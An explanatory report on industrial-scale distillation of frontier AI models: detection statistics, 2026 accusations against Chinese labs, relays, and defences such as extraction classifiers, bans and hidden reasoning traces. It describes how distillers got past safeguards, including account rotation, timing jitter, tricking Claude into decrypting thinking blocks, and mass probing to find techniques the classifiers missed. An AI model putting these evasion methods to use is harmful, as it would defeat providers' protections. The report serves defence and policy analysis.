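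This test needed less than an hour. It linked accounts whenever workers moved between them without pausing, with results 12.6 to 17.6 standard deviations from chance. It linked the legitimate company's accounts just as clearly. Software can identify a delay at the end of an answer and correct for it, but Khilar found that spreading the delay over the whole answer made it very hard to detect. Random pauses of up to two seconds between requests hid the link over 36 minutes, though they reduced each worker's speed by a quarter.

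The delay averaged 76 milliseconds per request when applied to everyone. Khilar recommends applying it only to accounts already under suspicion, which would spare most customers the delay.

### Fifty guilty accounts among 100,000

None of these experiments reproduces the proportion of campaign accounts that a large provider faces. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts, or 0.05 percent, belong to a campaign. Khilar estimates that one of his detectors would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of this size, a weekly false-alarm rate of 0.16 percent.

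Suppose the detector also flags 30 percent of the guilty accounts, near the top of the range found in much smaller populations. This is optimistic, since none of the detectors worked reliably when the campaign's share of accounts was this low. It would then flag 15 guilty accounts and 160 innocent ones, so about one flagged account in twelve would belong to the campaign. In the experiments, nearly all the flagged accounts were guilty, but the campaign made up a large part of the population.

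For nine in ten flagged accounts to be guilty, the detector would have to flag fewer than two innocent accounts a week. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.0017 percent, roughly a hundredth of Khilar's estimate.

A second test could help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. Suppose a timing test also flags 90 percent of the guilty accounts and 1 percent of the innocent ones. On average, 13.5 guilty and 1.6 innocent accounts would remain, so 89 percent of those remaining would be guilty.

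But the two tests' mistakes may well be related. A company running a benchmark from several accounts can trigger the query detector because its questions are alike, and the timing test because its accounts share software. If 80 of the 160 innocent accounts belong to such companies and the timing test confirms all of them, the confirmed accounts will include about 81 innocent ones and 13.5 guilty ones, so only 14 percent will be guilty. More analysis of queries or timing would do little to clear those companies, so the provider would need other evidence, such as payment records.

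## What have providers and governments caught in practice?

Since February 2026, American AI companies and the US government have published a series of reports, most of them accusing Chinese companies of distillation. The AI companies can report only what they noticed. Unlike a researcher running an experiment, they don't know every account that belongs to a campaign, so they can't count the ones their detectors missed.

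### The first disclosures

Three American companies reported campaigns in February 2026. OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo warning that DeepSeek was trying to replicate leading American models and use them in its own training, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. The national security publication Lawfare noted that Google cited an attack of about 100,000 queries on Gemini. Anthropic reported 16 million interactions with Claude, about 160 times Google's figure.

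Of the 16 million exchanges (requests with their answers) that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese labs, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1 percent. The roughly 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so outsiders can't convert this average into a daily rate.

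DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but left varied evidence. Its accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. Others asked it to grade work against a set of criteria, which produces scores that another model can train on. Anthropic then used request metadata to identify specific researchers at the lab.

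Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect, since the company used hundreds of them, of several types and over several access routes. Here too the metadata identified the operator, because it matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A buyer who wanted the best available training data would do this, but honest customers switch to new models too, so the move proves little by itself. Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans.

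### Accusations against Alibaba and Moonshot

In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused the lab behind Alibaba's Qwen models of distilling Claude, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

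According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), the campaign used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to produce more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, and a programmer using an AI coding tool could easily send more.

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Several researchers doubted this because the two models were released so close together.

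### The September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes distillation by seven Chinese labs. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, far more than the June letter did. The periods covered by the two counts overlap, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the counts relate. Even if the new total includes everything in the letter, about 122 million exchanges either took place after 5 June or were missing from the earlier count.

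Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. Anthropic doesn't say whether this prompt led it to discover the campaign, but an identical passage in millions of requests gives an auditor one of the easiest ways to link accounts. Alibaba mainly wanted examples of software engineering and of long tasks done with tools. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train its Qwen models.

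One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Anthropic found that Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, so this relay traffic was only a small part of the total.

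The daily averages differ enormously:

| Alleged operator | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
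| Moonshot, customer relay | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 5.6 |

The Zhipu figure assumes that Anthropic counted the accounts and the exchanges over the same ten days.

On Alibaba's busiest day, its accounts averaged one request every 100 seconds. A simple volume check should flag that, although some legitimate business customers send far more. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged about 39 requests a week, close to the 33 in Khilar's simulated campaigns. Detectors that examined one account at a time almost never caught the simulated campaigns, so an auditor would have had to examine Moonshot's accounts together.

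DeepSeek also forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, choosing people who used outside coding tools. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported in February. Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own models and later replayed them through Claude, so the prompts came from real users who weren't waiting for Claude's answers.

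Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to clean reasoning it had already extracted. It also tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when the model's safeguards interfered. It then switched to an older Claude model and a rival American lab's best model. A provider that blocks distillation of one model may send the distiller to a competitor, which will see only the part of the campaign that reaches its own service.

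One lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the results showed the lab which techniques the safeguards missed, and it used those in a larger campaign. An auditor who looked at the test requests together might have noticed the pattern before the larger campaign began.

### The joint advisory

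On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a public warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report covers all of these companies except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime.

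The companies allegedly reached the models through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, services that combine many models, and relays. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Some intermediaries automatically hide user information, and some of the companies' systems switch routes when a provider blocks one. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that StepFun divided sessions among a pool of employee accounts.

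The NSA, CISA and FBI ask providers to look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Their examples are subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and accounts with as much traffic as a large company. A provider can check for all three without reading any prompts. The agencies also want AI companies, cloud platforms and intermediaries to compare their records, and they recommend secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

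According to SecureWorld, other warning signs include accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands or millions of queries on one topic. Many of these signs have innocent explanations. A new business customer may start with a large batch job, and a company comparing models will switch between them often.

The advisory is only partly independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. It repeats details from company disclosures, such as MiniMax's move to a new Claude model within 24 hours. It also says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the advisory gives no direct evidence for it.

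In the section on DeepSeek, the NSA, CISA and the FBI list the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, after that period and long after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions of V3, and the agencies may have combined several campaigns into one. But readers can't rely on the list to determine which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

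### How much of this was query auditing?

Anthropic's two reports contain six broad kinds of evidence, which helped answer different questions:

| Evidence | Examples | What it helped to show |
|---|---|---|
| Query text | Alibaba's fixed prompt, DeepSeek's requests for written reasoning | Somebody was collecting training data |
| Volume | Heavy traffic concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning | The traffic didn't resemble ordinary use |
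| Timing | DeepSeek's synchronised accounts, MiniMax's rapid change of model | Accounts were working together |
| Payment | Payment methods shared between accounts | Which accounts belonged together |
| Network data and request metadata | Matching IP addresses, details that matched staff profiles | Who was behind the accounts |
| Other companies | The same actors and behaviour on their platforms | Whether the attribution was right |

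Query auditing in the strict sense uses the first row, and it can also count queries and record when they arrive. It therefore helped a good deal with detection but much less with attribution, because a fixed prompt can show that requests have a common source without showing who that source is. Anthropic says it attributed the campaign to Alibaba with high confidence, but its September report doesn't explain how it established the link.

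Anthropic also describes looking for relays first, using metadata and signs of irregular activity, and then trying to link the suspicious accounts to an organisation. It uses separate classifiers to look for extraction attempts. It doesn't say how many campaigns each method found first, so outsiders can't work out how many it would have missed without reading the queries.

The identity company Okta describes two other measures that don't depend on prompts. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government-issued identity document and a live selfie. It had also built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, which it planned to remove because it had developed other methods.

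Anthropic's task was easier in one respect than the one researchers usually study. It doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so once it had traced an account to a DeepSeek researcher, it knew the use was unauthorised, whatever the prompts were for. If an American competitor had bought access openly, Anthropic would still have had to distinguish distillation from testing or ordinary product development, which the published detectors couldn't do.

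The queries sometimes revealed more than the theory would suggest, because labs also used Claude to help build their distillation systems. Anthropic reports that SenseTime asked Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used it to develop training environments, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. An auditor can recognise a request for help with a distillation pipeline without a subtle statistical test, but a more careful distiller could use another model for that work.

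This kind of auditing also exposes people who have nothing to do with the campaign. Anthropic describes a Moonshot customer who uploaded surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's movements, and an engineer who revealed working passwords and internal code from large Chinese companies. Neither had reason to think an American company would receive this material. Investigators examined such conversations, either to help uncover the relay or after they had found it, so the audit intruded even on the privacy of people who had never signed up for Claude.

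### Relays and purchased answers

A relay resells access to a model, often at a fraction of the official price, by sending many customers' requests through its own accounts. In September, the security company Team Cymru reported more than 10,000 servers that masked malicious AI activity from China (Cimpanu, 2026, *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*). Companies also use this type of server legitimately, to store answers to repeated queries and reduce their bills, so finding one doesn't establish what its operator is doing.

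An account on a relay may carry queries from several people or even several organisations. In an investigation of biological research, Anthropic found a single account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. If an auditor compares that account's queries with an individual's normal behaviour, the result will be hard to interpret, whether or not one of the customers is a distiller.

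Grouping accounts raises the same problem on a larger scale. In February, Anthropic described a relay that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider can thus trace accounts to a relay through shared payment or network records without knowing which of the relay's customers is collecting training data.

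Moonshot's relay was close to the theoretical worst case because its prompts came from real users. Anthropic doesn't explain how it detected the relay. The fraudulent accounts may have been the main clue, or Moonshot's software may have left recognisable traces in the requests. The case shows that a provider can catch a relay, but it isn't evidence that the customers' questions alone are enough to do so.

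Relays can also collect answers for someone else. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from third-party vendors. Other companies had recorded these conversations while providing access to the model, and then sold them. MiniMax allegedly ran its own relay through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The relay offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

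Query audits can't detect this sale because the buyer never sends the provider a request, and the original user may have asked an ordinary question for an ordinary reason. A seller can also sell the same transcript to several labs without generating new traffic. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls purchased third-party conversations "an elusive vector".

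Anthropic discovered SenseTime's purchases anyway. The most likely explanation is that SenseTime had used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts. If so, auditing the query stream did help, but only because SenseTime was also using Claude to write code. A lab that bought transcripts but used other models for all its engineering work would leave the provider no such evidence.

A provider can still try to identify relays before they gather many conversations. It then needs information about a relay's business to determine whether the relay is allowed to save and resell answers, because its customers' prompts can be entirely innocent.

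### What the reports cannot measure

In September, Anthropic attributed a total of about 190 million exchanges to five of the labs, almost 12 times its February total. The increase could mean that distillation grew, that Anthropic became better at detecting it, or both. The counts also cover different periods, from 14 days for DeepSeek to three months for Alibaba and Moonshot.

No provider has published a detection rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many campaigns it missed. A provider could test its system with simulated campaigns, but the measured rate would depend on how closely the simulations resembled real campaigns. The known cases may be unusually easy to detect. Alibaba used a fixed prompt and sent millions of requests a day, and several labs left metadata that pointed to their staff. A slower campaign with varied prompts and better-hidden operators would be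 less likely to appear in a report.

The reports also omit the number of innocent accounts flagged or banned. Anthropic's figures for fraudulent accounts count only the cases it considered confirmed, so they leave out any false alarms its staff had to examine first. Without knowing how many innocent accounts were affected, the public can't judge whether more sensitive versions of the same methods would be acceptable.

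Even a successful detection may come late. Alibaba's campaign had been running since at least 22 April and was still active in July, after Anthropic complained to senators in June. The NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's first campaign to late 2024. An investigator may watch a campaign for some time to identify the whole network, but the distiller keeps receiving useful answers during that time.

Those 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the 800,000 answers that DeepSeek used to distil its own R1 into smaller models. The comparison is rough, because a coding task can require many exchanges and some of Alibaba's traffic supported research instead of providing training examples. Anthropic also doesn't say how many requests it blocked before returning an answer. Still, Alibaba had time to collect far more data than published experiments suggest it needs to improve a particular skill.

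### The response from China

The accused companies have said little. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported on 9 September that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai hadn't immediately responded to its request for comment. Alibaba hadn't replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June either. Outsiders therefore don't have the companies' explanation of the accounts and traffic, though their silence isn't an admission.

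The Chinese government has repeatedly denied the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis. It argued that Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that some already had world-leading abilities. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

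After the joint advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce defended distillation as a neutral and common technique that helps spread the benefits of AI (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It called broad geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese companies.

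These statements challenge the legitimacy of the providers' rules more directly than they dispute the facts in the providers' logs. Distillation can be common and still violate a contract, especially when the distiller uses false identities or stolen payment cards. Permission also matters when comparing the two countries, because a developer that publishes a model's parameters under a licence allowing distillation has permitted what Anthropic forbids.

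Chinese critics also question the American companies' motives. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, told them Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in how governments respond. In its February report, it cited the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

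The charge of double standards also has some merit. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint beside its September 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also noted that American AI companies face copyright lawsuits. This affects how much sympathy the companies deserve, but it isn't evidence about whether Alibaba operated the accounts.

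Outsiders can't verify that last point without the underlying records. Providers have reasons to keep those records private, because they contain customers' conversations and would reveal how the detectors work. A trusted investigator could examine them confidentially, but the public reports don't describe any such independent examination.

### How much does distillation explain?

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The exchanges are evidence of large-scale copying, but they don't show how much it improved the resulting models, which could have gained most of their abilities from other training.

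The clearest dispute concerns Kimi K3. In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop the model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). According to Shopifreaks (2026), researchers objected that Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left about two weeks to collect Fable's answers and train a very large model.

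The window may have been longer, because users were already objecting to Fable 5's safeguards in June. Moonshot could also have trained most of K3 earlier and added Fable's answers at the end. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 26 minutes to train a much smaller model on a thousand reasoning traces. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but weaker against the claim that Fable's answers improved it.

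Anthropic's own report gives the accusation little support, though. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more advanced Mythos-class models, and the only such attempt it describes is Zhipu's. Its head of public policy thanked Kratsios for his statement, but Anthropic doesn't accuse Moonshot of distilling Fable in the September report. The joint advisory from the same month says Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable data. The government may have had evidence from other companies or purchased transcripts, but it hasn't published enough to resolve the difference.

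American officials themselves say distillation has limits. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios thinks the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of American systems. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he doubted the copies' abilities would last. His view fits the early experiments in which imitation improved style more than knowledge, although later work with reasoning traces produced much larger gains.

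Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can substantially improve coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A large benefit is therefore plausible, but measuring the actual benefit would require training the same Chinese model with and without the harvested answers, which only the accused companies could do.

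## What happens after an alarm, and does it work?

A provider that suspects a customer of distillation can refuse requests, charge for failed attempts, slow the account down or ban it. It can also withhold part of each answer or secretly make the answers worse. Some alarms flag innocent customers, who then face the same measures as a distiller, and most of these measures give the distiller a clue about what triggered the alarm. Anthropic described its combination of measures in October 2026. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published a month later, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

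### Refusing requests and charging for them

Anthropic uses a classifier to block attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a detailed article on a Chinese financial news site about the October post, the classifier works in two stages and has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. That is close to the rate for Anthropic's safeguards against helping people develop biological weapons.

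The classifier blocks requests, so the 0.1 percent is presumably a share of innocent requests, not of innocent customers. An AI agent may need 200 requests to finish one programming task. If each innocent request independently had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, about 18 percent of such tasks would set off at least one. But most customers never send anything that looks like an extraction attempt, and the false alarms probably fall on a few developers with unusual software.

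This rate also can't be compared with the rates of detectors that look for colluding accounts. A request for Claude's hidden reasoning is suspicious whoever sends it, whereas a maths question is suspicious only if the sender plans to train on the answer. A classifier can therefore detect extraction attempts very accurately without helping much to identify distillers who collect ordinary answers.

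OpenAI tested its protections by having six AI models attack them, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's methods. O'Shei's blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in these tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

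That is a 270-fold improvement against those six attackers. A laboratory that studies the refusals and changes its approach may do better, as the one that sent Anthropic more than 12,000 test requests did. Such a laboratory loses one answer with each refusal and learns which technique to drop.

Charging for refused requests makes this kind of testing expensive. 许 reports that Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests on 24 September 2026, but only when the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. If each attempt costs five cents and 54 percent succeed, a reasoning trace costs about nine cents, and 800,000 traces cost about $74,000. If only 0.2 percent succeed, each trace costs $25, and 800,000 traces cost $20 million. Without the charge, the distiller would lose only time and accounts on failed attempts.

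Honest customers pay very little extra on average, because the charge affects at most one innocent request in a thousand. But they pay it for nothing, and a developer whose software keeps triggering the classifier will pay it repeatedly.

An older proposal, made by Adam Dziedzic and colleagues in 2022, would require a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it could read each prediction. Queries that revealed more about the model would get harder puzzles. In their experiments, this multiplied an attacker's computing work by up to 100 and an ordinary user's by up to two. They designed the method for classifiers. It depends on measuring how much each query reveals, which nobody can yet do for a distilled skill, and a company that trains large language models has plenty of computing power to solve the puzzles.

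A provider can also refuse to answer questions on a whole subject. Fable's safeguards obstructed Zhipu's attempt to distil its cybersecurity skills, and this didn't require identifying Zhipu. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a sensible trade-off for cybersecurity, where the answers themselves can be dangerous. Security professionals lose a useful tool, though, and a provider could hardly refuse programming questions in general, because many of its customers pay for help with programming.

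### Bans, usage limits and identity checks

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began, according to 许. OpenAI bans several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks, and 新智元 reports that the company often removes a whole network at once.

A fast ban limits what each account can collect. On the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts averaged about 860 exchanges each, so an account banned after two hours would have collected about 72. At that rate, collecting 800,000 answers would take about 11,000 accounts. If each one cost $10 to open, the total would be around $110,000, more than the roughly $80,000 price of the answers themselves at Claude Fable 5.2's list price. A limit of 1,000 answers per account added only $8,000.

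But this calculation assumes that every account lasts two hours, and the accounts banned fastest were probably the most conspicuous. Moonshot's relay accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day. At that pace, an account may not have sent anything suspicious in its first two hours.

A fast ban can also help a distiller work out what gave it away. If the provider closes an account two hours after the distiller changes its prompts, the new prompts are the likely reason. Waiting and closing a whole network at once makes it much harder to tell which account or request exposed the network, but the distiller keeps collecting answers in the meantime. Mistakes also do more harm when the provider bans whole networks, because a mistaken link can cut off a company's entire staff, or the ordinary customers of a relay who don't know whose accounts they are using.

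Slowing an account is milder than banning it and easier to reverse. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. If a limit halves an account's speed, the distiller has to wait twice as long or open twice as many accounts. The distiller also learns less from a lower limit than from a ban, since ordinary customers run into limits too. An innocent customer can keep working while the provider investigates.

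Bans and limits achieve little if new accounts are easy to open, and SecurityBrief UK notes that relay networks are built to replace banned accounts. Providers have therefore begun to check who their customers are. Anthropic asks some new customers for identity documents and a live selfie, and has tightened verification for education, security-research and start-up accounts, according to AI News.

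If identity checks raised the price of a usable account from $10 to $100, the 11,000 accounts in the example would cost $1.1 million. Distillers can respond by renting accounts from people who pass the checks, which may leave the provider with genuine documents that name someone other than the real user. The checks also delay honest customers, require them to hand over sensitive documents, and may exclude those who have no suitable ones. Students and new companies may find it hardest to show that they are legitimate because they have the shortest records. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

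### Withholding the reasoning

Providers can avoid much of this by withholding the most valuable material from everyone, so they don't need to identify distillers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now generally show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google quickly stopped showing Gemini's traces probably because it feared distillation. Early research on reasoning, including Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment with a thousand examples, had depended on those traces.

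Hiding the reasoning trace is hard because a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. Claude's API returns the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, as a "thinking block", and the customer's software sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers had found ways to make Claude decrypt and print these blocks by changing the conversation around them.

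The API now checks that each block comes back with the same messages, tools and instructions that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let it continue without the block. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Distillers therefore have a reason to buy older accounts, which are exempt on those four models.

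On several models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, another rule lets only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, reuse it. This makes bans more effective, because a distiller can no longer move encrypted reasoning to a new account and try to extract it there. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

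OpenAI takes a similar approach. O'Shei writes that the company's API drops the reasoning that follows an edited message, and that classifiers check for leaked reasoning in the instructions its models send to other software.

These rules treat all covered accounts alike, so they don't reveal who is under suspicion, but they do burden honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations, add reminders or change the available tools, any of which can alter the text around a thinking block. Their developers must either update the software or accept that Claude will lose its earlier reasoning, which can substantially increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic offers new features for making common changes without breaking the rules, and says that keeping conversations consistent can reduce costs by letting the API reuse stored work.

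O'Shei's more fundamental objection is that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. An AI agent's reasoning often shows the first sign that it is going wrong, so hiding the reasoning may let a faulty process run for longer. A summary preserves some of this warning, but the customer has to trust that it includes the part that matters. However, Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries protect privacy by keeping models from leaking sensitive text in their reasoning, such as memorised passwords.

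### What Anthropic measured

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's main result, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This is the same result as the 90 to 99 percent reduction in harvested data, which Anthropic describes as early evidence.

The effect is large, but the data that still gets through could be useful. In one ten-day operation, Zhipu used 770,609 exchanges to try to extract Claude's reasoning. If each had yielded a reasoning trace, a 90 percent cut would leave about 77,000 traces and a 99 percent cut about 7,700. Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model's mathematical ability with only 1,000 traces, although they chose them carefully and the model probably had much of the skill already. For a broad skill such as software engineering, the reduction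 may matter much more.

The measure counts reasoning tokens, so it leaves out the summaries and final answers that distillers can still buy. It would count a distiller as completely stopped if they switched from full traces to training on summaries, moved to another provider, or bought conversations from a relay.

Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If the new safeguards pushed some distillers into methods that its classifiers don't detect, measured extraction would fall more than actual extraction. A single total doesn't show how much each measure contributed either. Most of the reduction may have come from restricting thinking blocks, which is a change to the interface, rather than from detecting distillers.

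Defences also cost Anthropic money. 许 reports that the company gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Fable 5.2's list price, a trillion tokens would bring in $8 million as input or $40 million as output, though much of the traffic may have gone to cheaper models. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is easier, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. It wants other providers to build defences as well, because distillers can otherwise switch to the least protected model.

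### What are the remaining answers worth?

Anthropic also compared what a student model learns from full traces and from summaries, using SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. According to 许, a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the problems, and one trained on summarised traces solved 71.8 percent.

The 8.6-point difference shows that hiding the traces protects something. The 71.8 percent suggests that the summaries may teach a lot as well, but how much depends on the student's score before training. These are the possibilities for four assumed starting scores:

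| Assumed score before training | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.4 points | 41.8 points | 83% |
| 50% | 30.4 points | 21.8 points | 72% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

Withholding the traces removed most of the benefit of distillation for a student that was already strong, but a weak student can still get most of that benefit from what Anthropic sells to anyone with an account.

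Further training may reduce the difference. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable laboratory would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, but that earlier tests of distillation defences, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, measured student models immediately after distillation.

In their own experiments, the researchers trained models with up to three billion parameters on mathematics. They compared a student trained on an open model's full traces with one trained on approximate traces rebuilt from summaries. The second student did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on the harder problems, and both did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

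Distillation in these experiments mainly raised the chance that a student model would solve a problem at least once in many attempts. A student that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts has about a 63 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in a hundred tries, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever worked. An inaccurate trace can therefore still help if training on it lets the student solve the problem occasionally.

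OpenAI's results on cybersecurity and coding point the other way. Students trained on exact traces still did better than those trained on summaries after supervised training and "lightweight" reinforcement learning, O’Shei reports. More reinforcement learning might have closed the gap, or summaries may lose more of what matters in a long security task than in a maths problem. The Oxford-led experiments leave some doubt even in mathematics, because students trained on summaries sometimes lost more of their ability to solve easy problems.

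Together, these studies suggest that withholding traces makes distillation more expensive and probably less effective, but that the remaining answers still have some value. The extra cost matters least to a laboratory that already runs reinforcement learning on a large scale.

### Making answers worse in secret

The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful to them. Unlike a refusal or a ban, a secret change doesn't immediately alert the distiller, who continues to pay and may train on the damaged answers before discovering the problem.

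The same advisory warns that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A customer can test the model with questions whose answers it already knows, much as Canetti and Karchmer's covert learner does. If a model normally answers 90 percent of these questions correctly and the provider reduces that to 80 percent, the customer needs about 150 questions to notice the change nine times out of ten, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. Noticing a reduction to 89 percent would take about 12,000 questions. A change small enough to stay hidden for long may therefore do the distiller little harm, unless it damages only the reasoning and leaves the final answers correct.

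Innocent customers have much more to lose. A customer who receives a refusal can complain or use another model, but one who receives a subtly wrong answer may put it into a product or a medical study. Most will not run thousands of test questions to check whether the answers are wrong.

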